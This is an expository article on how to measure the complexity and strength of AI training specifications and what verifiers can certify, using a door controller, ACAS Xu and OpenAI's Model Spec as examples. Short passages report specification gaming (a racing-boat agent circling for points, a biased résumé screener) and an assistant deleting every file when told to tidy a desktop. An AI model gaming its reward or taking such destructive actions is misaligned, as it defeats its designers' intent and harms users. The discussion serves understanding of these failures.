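# Measuring the complexity of AI training specifications and what they can certify about learned systems

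## What a training specification is and what it means to certify a system

A training specification is any statement of intended behaviour that people use to train or judge a learned system. A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from fitting numerical parameters to data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. The specification can be a formula, a document in ordinary English, a scoring rule, or a collection of examples with correct answers. A certificate is evidence that establishes a stated claim about a system's behaviour under stated assumptions. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices already go through strict safety certification, and Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that AI systems in comparably dangerous roles should meet standards at least as strict. Whether they can meet such standards depends partly on the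 specification, because a certificate can only establish a claim that someone has stated.

### A door controller with 256 possible behaviours

Most learned systems are too large to examine completely, so it helps to have one that is not. Take a controller for the outer door of a building. It reads three bits (valid badge, alarm, fire) and either opens the door or keeps it closed. Three bits give 2³ = 8 possible inputs. A behaviour is a full assignment of "open" or "closed" to those eight inputs, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible behaviours. Any controller without memory or randomness has exactly one of them, whether an engineer wired it by hand or a neural network learned it. Suppose the building's owners want the door to open for everyone in a fire, and otherwise only for a valid badge while the alarm is off:

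| Valid badge | Alarm | Fire | What the owners want |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | closed |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | open |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | closed |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | closed |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | open |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | open |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | open |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | open |

### Four forms of specification

A formal property is a specification with an exact mathematical meaning, so each behaviour either satisfies it or does not. One example for the door is "for every input with fire = 1, the output is open". This property fixes four rows of the table and leaves the other four free, so 16 behaviours satisfy it. These behaviours make up its permitted set.

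Engineers have written properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. In one version of the system, 45 small neural networks score five possible advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ten properties of these networks. The first concerns a distant, slow intruder, and it is precise enough to settle whether a given input and output violate it. If the other aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, and one's own aircraft is flying at 1,145 feet per second or more, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500.

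Many intentions are hard to express as formulas. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) notes the difficulty of defining mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and adds that anyone who could do so would probably not need a neural network. Fairness is easier to specify. For a network that grants loans, a fairness property requires that any two applicants who agree on every non-sensitive feature receive the same decision, which can be written as a formula without defining a good borrower.

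A written rule set is a specification in ordinary language. OpenAI publishes one, the Model Spec, for its language models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the document ranks instructions by authority. Some rules apply whatever the user asks, and others are defaults that a user can switch off. The rules come with short worked examples. In one, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. A compliant model writes the plan, and a model that first raises the ethics of the venture violates the spec. Unlike with the aircraft property, readers can still disagree about whether borderline replies comply.

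A reward function assigns a number to what the system does, and training searches for behaviour that collects a high total. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) describe a boat-racing video game in which the reward was the points the boat earned. A reward function ranks behaviours but does not by itself divide them into acceptable and unacceptable ones. To decide whether a system meets the specification, somebody must also set a minimum total or require the maximum.

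The remaining form of specification is a set of labelled examples, which pair inputs with the outputs the designers want. ACAS Xu's networks, at under 3 megabytes, are a compact replacement for a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes that its developers had been using to map sensor measurements to advisories. Each entry in the table works as a labelled example. Examples fix the output only for the inputs they list. If the door's owners provide five of the eight rows in their table, eight different behaviours still fit, because each of the other three rows can take either output.

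### What designers intend, what they write, and what the system does

Rudner and Toner distinguish the ideal specification (what the designer wants), the design specification (the proxy the designer builds in) and the revealed specification (how the deployed system behaves). More simply, these are the intention, the specification and the behaviour, and each can mistakenly differ from the one before it.

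The boat shows a gap between intention and specification. It learned to circle in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) calls such cases specification gaming and attributes them to a misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. A certificate that the boat scores highly would still have been correct. An Amazon tool for screening résumés, which Rudner and Toner also describe, went wrong less visibly. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. The tool therefore learned to favour applicants who resembled them, and it marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain".

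The aircraft networks illustrate the other gap, between specification and behaviour. One property requires the network to output either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" when the two aircraft are far apart vertically and the previous advisory was "weak left". Katz and colleagues found an input for which the network gave neither, and its output also differed from the lookup table's. The same discrepancy had already appeared in simulations, and the remedy was to retrain the network.

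Another property required that, for a distant and slow intruder, "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scoring advisory. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. The researchers then judged the violations acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The mathematics cannot establish whether the formula misstated the researchers' intention from the start or the intention changed after they saw the results.

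Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that publishing a model specification does the public little good without separate evidence that the model follows it, because people may otherwise trust a model that ignores its specification or avoid one that follows it.

### Certificates and verifiers

A verifier is a procedure that takes a system and a claim about it and tries to certify the claim. It is sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true claim of the kind it handles. Neither property is enough to make a verifier useful, because a procedure that always returns "don't know" is sound and one that certifies everything is complete.

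For the door, a verifier that tries all eight inputs is both sound and complete. A weaker verifier might certify "the door opens whenever there is a fire" only for a controller that opens on every input. It would never be wrong, but it would fail to certify the controller the owners want.

Incomplete verifiers for neural networks fail in a similar way. Many of them compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every output for a whole region of inputs. If the entire range is acceptable, so is the network's behavior in that region. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining networks' decisions, notes that the range can be too loose to prove a property that is true. For example, if x is between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0. But a method that tracks only ranges subtracts the interval [0, 1] from itself and gets [−1, 1], so it cannot certify that the answer stays below 0.5.

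Definitions of soundness vary between papers. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) allows three answers (holds, violated, unknown) and calls a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier answers "holds". *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) also requires every counterexample a sound verifier produces to be genuine. A tool that raises false alarms can therefore be sound by the first definition but not by the second. The plain definition above agrees with the survey's, because a false alarm wastes effort without certifying anything.

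Soundness and completeness are also easier to prove for a method than for the program that runs it. Katz and colleagues prove both for the rules of Reluplex, their verification method, but acknowledge that their implementation does not guarantee soundness because it uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Although the method is certain to answer eventually, the implementation ran out of time on 4 of the 45 networks when checking the property about distant, slow intruders.

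### One output, every input, or a failure rate

The narrowest claim is that a model's answer to one particular input is correct. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) imagine a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob knows that the model scores 90% on algebra benchmarks, but that figure is an average and doesn't guarantee that 42 is correct.

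They propose having the model prove each answer to a verifier through a series of questions and replies. The verifier is a fixed algorithm that people write and analyse, not a learned one. Its soundness is probabilistic. For every input and any model, however powerful or deceptive, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with probability at most a small number s. Bob can then rely on an individual answer that passes, even if the model is often wrong.

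A wider claim covers every input in a stated domain. It has the form "for all x in X, g(x, N(x)) ≥ 0", where N is the network, X is the domain, and g is a function that is negative exactly when the output is unacceptable. "The door opens whenever fire = 1" is a claim of this type over a domain of four inputs, and the ACAS Xu properties are claims of this type over infinite domains. Testing cannot prove the ACAS Xu properties. Earlier certification work ran the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues call insufficient to show that a continuous network has no faulty behaviour between the tested points.

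The third kind of claim is about the failure rate on a distribution, which is a rule for how often each input occurs. For example, a door controller might ignore the fire bit and open exactly when there is a valid badge and no alarm. If one reading in 10,000 comes during a fire, this controller does something the owners don't want at most once in 10,000 readings. But during a fire, it keeps people without badges locked inside the burning building. Once a fire starts, the distribution changes so that every reading has fire = 1, and the old failure rate can't be used to predict the new one.

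If a claim holds for every input, the failure rate is zero on any distribution over the same domain. A low failure rate can establish that the claim holds for every input if each input has at least some known probability p. A single failure would then make the rate at least p, so a rate below p rules out failures. With eight equally likely inputs, p is 1/8, and a test can easily show that the rate is lower. A language model has a practically endless number of possible prompts, so p is far too small for any test to show this.

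Failure rates are usually estimated from samples, and the estimates depend on further assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of concluding that a car probably fails less than once per million miles because it drove a million miles without a safety driver stepping in. The evidence is weaker than "probably" suggests. If failures are independent, a car that averages exactly one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving that far without one. The conclusion also no longer follows if conditions change, for instance if human drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars.

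Some published scores don't even estimate a failure rate. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI models on 596 prompts covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec, with another model as the grader. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such requests occur in real use, and Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute numbers too seriously. The scores are more useful for comparing models.

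### Why training toward a specification does not prove that the result meets it

Training adjusts a system's parameters until it does well on the training inputs by some numerical measure. It does not check how the system behaves on other inputs. For example, a network that learns to control the door from a year of logs without a fire can match every label and still do anything on the four fire rows.

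OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and lists reasons why its models do not yet fully reflect it. Training may lag behind changes to the document, or accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. No training process covers every situation that arises in real use. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then act differently in new situations. More training may reduce these problems, but it does not produce evidence that they are gone.

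Proof starts with the finished system and a claim about it, regardless of how the system was trained. This holds even when Amit and colleagues train models specifically to convince their verifier, where the training affects how often a model succeeds. The verifier guarantees that accepted wrong answers make up at most a fraction s of all answers. If it accepts at least a fraction β of a model's answers on some distribution, then at least β − s of the answers are correct. With β at 95% and s at 1%, at least 94% are correct. The protection against wrong answers comes only from the verifier, and a badly trained model has fewer answers accepted.

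A certificate depends on the system, the verifier and the claim, and the claim comes from the specification. A fuller specification may therefore support a stronger certificate. In the door example, the owners' complete table is longer than the fire rule and permits only one behaviour, while the fire rule permits 16. But someone could also write the fire rule as four separate sentences, one for each combination of badge and alarm, and the longer text would permit the same 16 behaviours. Does a specification that is longer, or contains more information, guarantee more in general?

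## Measuring the length of a specification

To find out whether longer specifications guarantee more, people must first choose a measure of length. They can count pages, rules, or the symbols in a formula, measure the size of the compressed text, or look for the shortest computer program that does the same job. Which of two specifications is longer can depend on the measure.

### Pages, words and rules

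OpenAI's Model Spec has grown quickly by everyday measures of length. OpenAI released the first draft in 2024 and warned in *Introducing the Model Spec* that it was not exhaustive and would change. That draft was around 10 pages long, and the February 2025 version was 63 pages, according to Techyes' *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics*. The version published on 27 October 2025 has about 240,000 characters, or roughly 40,000 words (OpenAI, 2025).

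Later revisions both added and removed text, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17. In August 2026 it added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits, and deleted some outdated guidance.

Page counts depend on layout, and word counts include much that is not a rule. For example, the overview of OpenAI's Model Spec is mainly for human readers, and the main body contains commentary as well as instructions. But OpenAI also says the public version may not include every detail, so its length may understate how much the company wants from its models.

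Counting rules leaves out padding, but someone has to decide where one rule ends and the next begins. One of the 225 clauses that Guo and Wolfe tested requires the model to follow all applicable system, developer and user instructions, unless a higher-authority instruction conflicts with them. It counts as one rule, although it covers every applicable instruction the model receives. A count also gives the same weight to a prohibition that nobody can override and a style preference that even a hint can override.

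### Nodes in a formula

A common measure of a formal property's length is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, a diagram of how the formula is built. Each variable and each connective, such as "and" or "not", is a node. The door rule "if there is a fire, the output is open" has three nodes: "fire", "open" and the arrow that joins them.

Written out as four clauses, one for each combination of badge and alarm, the same rule has 35 nodes. The owners' complete table needs only eight, because the door should open exactly when there is a fire, or there is a valid badge and no alarm. In symbols, → means "if … then", ↔ "exactly when", ∨ "or", ∧ "and", and ¬ "not":

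| Formula | Nodes | Behaviours it permits |
|---|---|---|
| fire → open | 3 | 16 |
| the same rule as four clauses | 35 | 16 |
| open ↔ (fire ∨ (badge ∧ ¬alarm)) | 8 | 1 |

The longest formula is therefore much weaker than a formula less than a quarter of its size. Node counts also depend on which connectives the language has. Without ↔, the formula for the complete table has to include both directions separately and grows from 8 nodes to 17.

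A more serious limitation is that every symbol counts as one node, whatever it stands for. The formula ¬harmful(reply) has three nodes, the same as the fire rule. A door controller receives "fire" as a bit from a sensor, but somebody still has to define "harmful".

### Compressed size and the shortest program

File compressors such as zip replace a repeated passage with a short reference to an earlier copy, so four nearly identical clauses take up little more space than one. But a compressor finds only the kinds of pattern it was designed to find. A million digits of π take up a million bytes as plain text. An ordinary compressor can't get them much below 415,000 bytes because it finds no pattern in them, although a program a few hundred characters long can print them all.

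The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal computer, one that can run any program. It therefore takes account of every pattern that a program could exploit. *Algorithmic information theory*, a Scholarpedia article, contrasts two 64-bit strings. One is "01" repeated 32 times, which is easy to describe. The other looks patternless and "presumably" has no description simpler than the string itself.

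Kolmogorov complexity, K, does not depend on how long the program runs. *Complexity and Intelligence* describes a short program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms and prints the winner. The winner may be very intricate, but its K is no greater than the length of the program. This can mislead someone who has to apply a specification, because a short description that takes a trillion years to unpack is no use to them. Leonid Levin's version of the measure accounts for running time by adding its logarithm to the length of the program.

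K also does not depend on whether the string means anything. A random sequence of 240,000 letters would specify nothing, but it would almost certainly have a higher Kolmogorov complexity than the Model Spec.

### Why the choice of programming language matters

The length of the shortest program depends on the language. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

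|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c.

The proof uses an interpreter for B written in A. Putting this interpreter in front of any B program makes an A program with the same output, so K_A(x) is at most K_B(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter, which depends on the two languages but not on x.

For very long strings, the constant hardly matters. If c is 100,000 bits and x has a complexity of 10 billion bits, changing the language changes the result by at most 0.001%. But most specifications are much shorter. The complete table for the door is the eight-bit string 01001111. The Python program print("01001111") has 17 characters, or 136 bits, nearly all of which reflect the conventions of Python rather than the door. Even the Model Spec is only about 1.9 million bits before compression, so a constant of 100,000 bits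 could reverse a comparison between it and another document of similar size.

The constant can also be arbitrarily large. Someone could change any programming language so that the program "0" prints the Model Spec and every other program has to begin with a "1". The new language can still do everything the old one could, but the complexity of the Model Spec falls to one digit, while that of every other string rises by one digit. The theorem still holds, because c is now about as large as the Model Spec's old complexity. A statement such as "this specification has a complexity of 5,000 bits" therefore means little unless the language is named and was chosen without the specification in mind.

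### Why compression gives only an upper limit

No program can compute K(x) for every x. Suppose one could. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order of length and print the first one with complexity above a billion bits. Such a string must exist, because there are only finitely many programs of a billion bits or less, and each outputs at most one string.

But the second program consists only of the first program, a little search code and the number one billion, which takes 30 bits to write. Unless the first program is huge, the total is far below a billion bits. The second program has then printed a string that no program shorter than a billion bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the first program is huge, a larger threshold n gives the same contradiction, because writing n takes only about log₂ n bits.

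Trying all the shorter programs doesn't get around this, because some of them run forever and there is no general method for telling which. A program that prints x shows that K(x) is at most that program's length, but we usually can't rule out a shorter one, which is why the Scholarpedia article uses the word "presumably". Chaitin's theorem strengthens this difficulty into a limit on what a given set of axioms can prove.

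A description must also reproduce an object exactly to give an upper limit on its complexity. The ACAS Xu networks are far smaller than the lookup table they replaced, but they do not reproduce every entry. An upper limit based on them would have to count the networks, the code that runs them, and a list of corrections.

### What the reader already knows

The conditional complexity K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x given y as input. If y contains most of what is needed to produce x, K(x | y) can be small even when K(x) is large. A program can produce x by first producing y and then using it, so K(x) is at most K(y) + K(x | y), plus a small term for joining the two programs.

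The rule "Do no harm" is ten characters long. It can be this short because its reader already knows what injuries are, which drugs are dangerous together, and when a surgeon's incision counts as treatment. If x is a full account of which actions the rule permits and y is everything the reader knows, ten characters may be a fair estimate of K(x | y), but not of K(x).

Readers can also derive different specifications from the same text. Suppose the instruction for the door is "open in an emergency". A reader who thinks only of fires gets the fire rule, which permits 16 behaviours. Another reader may count alarms as emergencies too, which fixes six rows and leaves four behaviours, none of them the one the owners want. OpenAI gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files.

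A specification can get shorter because the models it is written for improve. OpenAI explains that some of the Model Spec's policies made up for its models' limited intelligence. For instance, the spec used to advise models to show their work before answering problems that require calculation, but newer models learn to do this in training. The guidance that OpenAI deleted in August 2026 was for models that predate its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering.

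OpenAI argues that even a highly intelligent model needs more than the instruction "be helpful and safe", because intelligence on its own may be enough in mathematics, where there are objective criteria for success, but does not determine how to trade one value against another. If that instruction were the only rule, the model would make every decision about what to refuse, and people would have no text in which to debate those decisions. In terms of conditional complexity, a reader's knowledge can shorten a rule only where it already settles the answer, so the specification has to include any choice its writers make.

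### Rules as programs that check behaviour

One way to stop relying on the reader is to write the rule as a program that decides whether behaviour complies. Some rules hardly get longer when written this way. A checker for the fire rule needs only two or three lines of code to run the controller on the four inputs with fire = 1 and confirm that each output is "open".

Other rules become much longer. The Model Spec has a guideline against swearing, but a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides it. So the checker needs a list of swear words and also a way to determine from the conversation, and perhaps from the user's history, whether this user would welcome swearing. To check "do no harm", it would need to recognise a wrong dose of medicine, among countless other things.

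*Specifications Don't Exist*, from the formal methods company Galois, says that useful formal specifications often use relatively simple mathematics, draw a clear boundary around the system, and have the agreement of both designers and users. The fire rule fits this description well, but harm has no clear boundary, and people disagree about what it includes.

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) defines a formalised specification as a program that takes any other program and returns whether it satisfies the specification. The complexity of the specification is the length of the shortest program that does this. This measure depends only on which systems pass, so unlike a page count, it is the same for every wording of the same rule.

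Taken literally, the definition requires a checker that cannot exist. Rice's theorem, a classic result in computability theory, shows that no program can decide a non-trivial question about the behaviour of every possible program. The definition works if the checker only has to handle systems that always finish and have a limited number of inputs, like the door controller. It could also check individual replies instead of whole systems.

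Guo and Wolfe check individual replies with a grader, GPT-5 Thinking, which receives the Model Spec, the conversation and a short rubric explaining what compliance means in that case. It scores each reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and the reply complies if the median is 6 or 7. Guo and Wolfe write that the Model Spec should in theory be enough without the rubric, but that in practice the rubric makes the grading more accurate. The full checker therefore includes the Model Spec, the rubrics and all the parameters of a large language model, which take up far more space than 240,000 characters. Even then, it defines what this grader accepts, which may differ from what OpenAI intended.

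El-Mhamdi and colleagues report a conjecture that many tasks can't be formally specified in fewer than a million lines of code. They don't derive the figure or name a source for it. They cite the European Union's AI Act as an example of a long specification, which has 144 pages and is still far from formal. They also mention the standards for web languages such as HTML.

These examples make the conjecture plausible but don't prove it, because a specification written as a long document might still have a short checker. A counting argument shows that complex specifications exist. The door has 256 possible behaviours, so there are 2²⁵⁶ possible permitted sets. There are far fewer short programs than that, so in any programming language more than 99.9% of the sets need a checker of at least 246 bits. These numbers grow very quickly as inputs are added. However, the specifications people care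 about are not chosen at random from all possible ones. The fire rule is among the few with a very short checker, and nobody has shown that the specifications for content recommendation or translation are not among them too.

Apart from the problem of length, El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that people may not agree on a specification at all, for instance in content moderation. They suggest specifying how to make the decision instead, as constitutions do for laws. One system they cite, WeBuildAI, helps the people involved in a food-donation programme choose the recipients together. Such a procedure can be much shorter than a list of all the decisions it produces.

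### How long a description of human values must be

A similar question arises on a larger scale in a long-running dispute about human values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that nobody can describe these values briefly. Arbital's *Complexity of value* states the claim in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. If an AI can't learn more from observing humans after its designers finish it, its goals must contain a large amount of information, so any simple goal meant to be sufficient by itself is almost certainly wrong.

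The claim is hard to prove because K, though easy to bound from above, is hard to bound from below. Its support comes from simple goals that turned out badly. The racing boat's goal of collecting points, for example, was very short and left out finishing the race. Each such failure shows that a particular short description is wrong, and as failures accumulate, it seems less likely that a good short description exists.

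The usual reply is that designers can point to human values without describing them. An instruction such as "find out what people want, and ask them when in doubt" is short even if the answer is complicated. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* explains a proposal by the AI researcher Paul Christiano to model a human brain mathematically and specify an environment in which it could spend centuries reflecting on what is good. The AI's goal is then whatever the brain concludes. Like the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, this goal is easy to define and extremely hard to calculate.

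The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. Yudkowsky's claim is about K(values), while the reply is about K(values | humans), which can be small even when K(values) is huge. Arbital's version allows for this, since it rules out only simple solutions that are not "meta". The two sides still disagree about whether a short pointer would pick out the right thing.

If the pointer is "whatever best explains how people behave", one reason for doubt is that the same behaviour can fit different accounts of what a person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who tries to split a person's behaviour into what the person wants and how the person makes decisions. For example, a guard might let in a visitor with a forged badge. Perhaps the guard wants to keep intruders out and made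 a mistake. Perhaps the guard is perfectly rational and wanted to let in exactly the people who got in. Or the guard may want nothing and simply act this way. All three explanations fit everything the guard does.

Choosing the simplest explanation does not help. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The second and third explanations are that description plus a few extra bits, so the sensible explanation can be shorter than them by at most a small constant, and it may well be longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs further assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which observation alone can't supply. Those assumptions have to go into the specification, which makes it longer.

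Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warned that defining a person as the shortest program that reproduces a record of their behaviour may fail to pick out the person. If the universe is deterministic and has simple laws, the shortest program may be a simulation of the whole universe plus directions to where the record appears. This program would reproduce the record perfectly but contain no separate model of the person that designers could question about new situations.

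Christiano also noted that the simulation might contain other agents with far greater resources than the person. These agents could alter the person's surroundings and so control the program's output. Changing the measure of complexity might prevent one of these problems, but he saw no ready way to prevent them all.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops a later version of this worry. The Solomonoff prior assigns more probability to the outputs of shorter programs. The concern is that some short programs simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants, who could try to influence anyone relying on the prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* objects that the prior is incomputable, so the inhabitants could not use it themselves or simulate anyone who does. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* is by a former sceptic who was partly persuaded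 by discussions at a conference. Whoever is right, the simpler problem from 2011 remains, because a short program for the whole universe could replace a model of the person even if nobody in that universe was trying to deceive anyone.

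## Measuring how much a specification rules out

Page counts, node counts and Kolmogorov complexity all measure a text or a program. Another measure is the number of behaviours a specification excludes, regardless of its wording. This number is easy to calculate for the door controller.

### Logical strength and bits

One specification is logically stronger than another if it implies the other but is not implied by it. Its permitted set is then strictly smaller. For example, "if there is a fire, open" is stronger than "if there is a fire, open, unless the alarm is on". Every controller that follows the first rule also follows the second, but a controller that stays shut when there is both a fire and an alarm follows only the second.

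Strength matters for certification because a certificate for a specification also covers everything the specification implies. For example, a proof that a controller obeys the fire rule also proves that it obeys every weaker rule.

Implication puts some rules in order but does not give amounts. To get an amount, take the fraction of possible behaviours that the specification permits:

information in bits = −log₂(behaviours permitted ÷ behaviours possible).

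Each output that a rule fixes halves the set of permitted behaviours and so adds one bit. The fire rule fixes the output for four inputs, so it carries 4 bits and permits 16 of the 256 behaviours. The version with the exception fixes the output for only two inputs, so it carries 2 bits and permits 64 behaviours, although its formula is twice as long.

| Rule | Nodes | Behaviours it permits | Bits |
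|---|---|---|---|
| open ∨ ¬open | 4 | 256 | 0 |
| (fire ∧ ¬alarm) → open | 6 | 64 | 2 |
| (¬badge ∧ ¬fire) → ¬open | 8 | 64 | 2 |
| fire → open | 3 | 16 | 4 |
| open ↔ badge | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| open ↔ (fire ∨ (badge ∧ ¬alarm)) | 8 | 1 | 8 |

The rule at the top of the table is a tautology, a statement that is true whatever happens. Adding tautologies makes a specification longer without changing which behaviours it permits.

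The rule "open exactly when there is a valid badge" has only three nodes but carries the maximum of 8 bits. It is still a bad rule, because it ignores fires. Bits measure how much behavior a rule determines, and a rule can determine all of it and still be wrong.

The same scale works for labelled examples. Each row of the table that the door's owners provide counts as one bit, so five rows count as 5 bits. A rule in ordinary language has no definite number of bits until someone decides exactly which behaviours comply with it.

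The number of bits also depends on which behaviours count as possible. Suppose the door receives a fourth input bit, for the temperature, that none of the rules mention. There are now 16 possible inputs, and the fire rule fixes the output for eight of them, so it carries 8 bits instead of 4. The count for every other rule in the table doubles too, so the rules stay in the same order, but a figure like "4 bits" means little without a description of the system.

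### Semantic information

This way of measuring information comes from the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who wanted to measure what a sentence asserts (*An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, 1952). Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published a few years earlier, measured how rare a message was, and Shannon deliberately left out what the message meant.

Their main example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person has four possible descriptions, so the group has 4³ = 64 possible states. They define the content of a sentence by the states it excludes. "The first person is a young man and the second is a young woman" excludes 60 states and leaves four. If all states have equal weight, the sentence carries log₂(64 ÷ 4) = 4 bits.

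A tautology excludes no states and carries 0 bits, while a contradiction excludes every state and carries infinitely many. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accept this result, remarking that a contradiction is "too informative to be true". A contradictory specification therefore rules out more than any consistent one, but no system can satisfy it.

On their definition, the sentence "17 × 19 = 323" also carries no information. They explain this by imagining an ideal receiver who knows all of logic and mathematics and sees every consequence immediately. Real readers can't do this, so two rules with the same number of bits can differ greatly in how hard they are to apply. A measure for real readers would need weights that reflect what those readers have proved so far.

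### Rules that implication cannot rank

The fire rule and the rule "if there is no badge and no fire, stay closed" do not imply each other, because a door that always opens satisfies only the first and a door that never opens satisfies only the second. We therefore cannot rank them by implication, but we can rank them by bits, since the fire rule has 4 bits and the other has 2.

This ranking is less useful than one based on implication. The fire rule has more bits, but a certificate for it does not establish that the door keeps strangers out. The badge-only rule, "open exactly when there is a valid badge", has twice as many bits as the fire rule and contradicts it.

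Adding up the scores of individual rules can also give the wrong total. The fire rule and the rule about strangers concern different inputs, so together they carry 4 + 2 = 6 bits. But adding "if there is a fire, open, unless the alarm is on" to the fire rule contributes nothing, because the fire rule already implies it. The total can also be larger than the sum, so weak rules can together form a strong specification. Carnap and Bar-Hillel describe two statements that each leave 32 of 64 possibilities open, so each carries 1 bit. The two sets of 32 have only one possibility in common, so together the statements carry 6 bits.

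### Systems that run forever

The door controller has no memory, so a table describes it completely. A lift controller is different, because what matters is the whole sequence of button presses and movements. Engineers often write rules for such systems in linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It adds operators for time to the usual connectives:

- G means "always";
- F means "eventually";
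- X means "at the next step".

The formula G(fire → X open) requires that whenever there is a fire, the door is open one step later. Combining G and F gives GF p, which means p happens infinitely often, and FG p, which means p holds forever from some point on.

The fraction of behaviours permitted no longer works as a measure when runs are infinitely long. A system with three on/off signals, a, b and c, has eight possible combinations at each step. The rule "always c" allows four of them, so after n steps it permits a fraction (1/2)ⁿ of all sequences, which is n bits. The rule "always a and b" allows two combinations per step, which gives 2n bits. Both totals grow without limit as n increases, but the second grows twice as fast.

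Entropy measures this rate. If r is the number of combinations at each step and Aₙ is the set of permitted beginnings of length n, the entropy is the long-run value of

(1/n) × log_r(size of Aₙ).

The entropy is 1 with no rule, 2/3 for "always c", and 1/3 for "always a and b". A lower entropy means a stronger rule, so "always a and b" is stronger than "always c" by this measure, although neither rule implies the other.

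### Why entropy is too coarse for fairness conditions

*A Weakness Measure for GR(1) Formulae* (Cavezza, Alrajeh and György, 2018) aims to compare assumptions about a system's environment. GR(1) is a part of linear temporal logic that engineers use to generate controllers automatically. A GR(1) formula has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system meets these guarantees". The assumptions and guarantees can include conditions on the first step, invariants (rules about the current and next step that always hold), and fairness conditions of the form GF p.

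Sometimes no controller can meet the guarantees in every environment, so engineers have to add assumptions. They prefer the weakest assumptions that suffice, because the resulting controller works in more environments.

Entropy cannot distinguish between fairness conditions. No finite sequence violates "button 1 is pressed infinitely often", since someone can always press the button later, so the entropy is the same as with no rule. Cavezza and colleagues illustrate this with the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about processes that compete for shared resources. When they add the requirement that no philosopher starves, the entropy stays at 0.0718.

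Instead they use Hausdorff dimension, which mathematicians developed to measure the size of fractals. It depends on how much freedom a run has once it has settled into the states it will visit forever. For a single signal a, the rule FG a allows anything for any finite time, after which a must stay on. The rule has entropy 1 because every finite beginning is possible, but dimension 0 because a run has only one choice at each step after it settles.

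Dimension alone still does not distinguish fairness conditions. GF p never rules out any next step, so its dimension is 1 whenever p is possible. However, the runs that violate GF p satisfy FG ¬p, and their dimension does depend on p. Suppose a lift has three buttons that can be pressed in any combination. Runs that violate "button 1 is pressed infinitely often" eventually use only four of the eight combinations, so their dimension is 2/3. Runs that violate "button 2 or 3 is pressed infinitely often" eventually use only two, so their dimension is 1/3. The condition on button 1 therefore excludes more than the condition on buttons 2 and 3.

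Cavezza and colleagues combine the two ideas in a pair of numbers. The first is the dimension of the runs that the whole formula permits, and a lower value means a stronger formula. The second, used only to break ties, is the dimension of the runs that the fairness conditions exclude, and a higher value means a stronger formula. In their lift example, which includes other assumptions about the buttons, the condition on button 1 scores (0.7925, 0.695) and the condition on buttons 2 and 3 scores (0.7925, 0.5975).

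### When the measure respects implication

If one formula implies another, its dimension is never higher than the other's. But the two dimensions can be equal even when the first formula is strictly stronger. For example, "always stopped" is strictly stronger than "once stopped, stopped forever", but both have dimension 0.

Cavezza and colleagues prove that this cannot happen between two invariants if the weaker one is strongly connected, meaning that a run can always return to a position where all its original options are open. They note that handwritten assumptions usually have this property, because people naturally let an environment reset. But an irreversible event breaks it, and many of the failures that safety rules are meant to prevent are irreversible.

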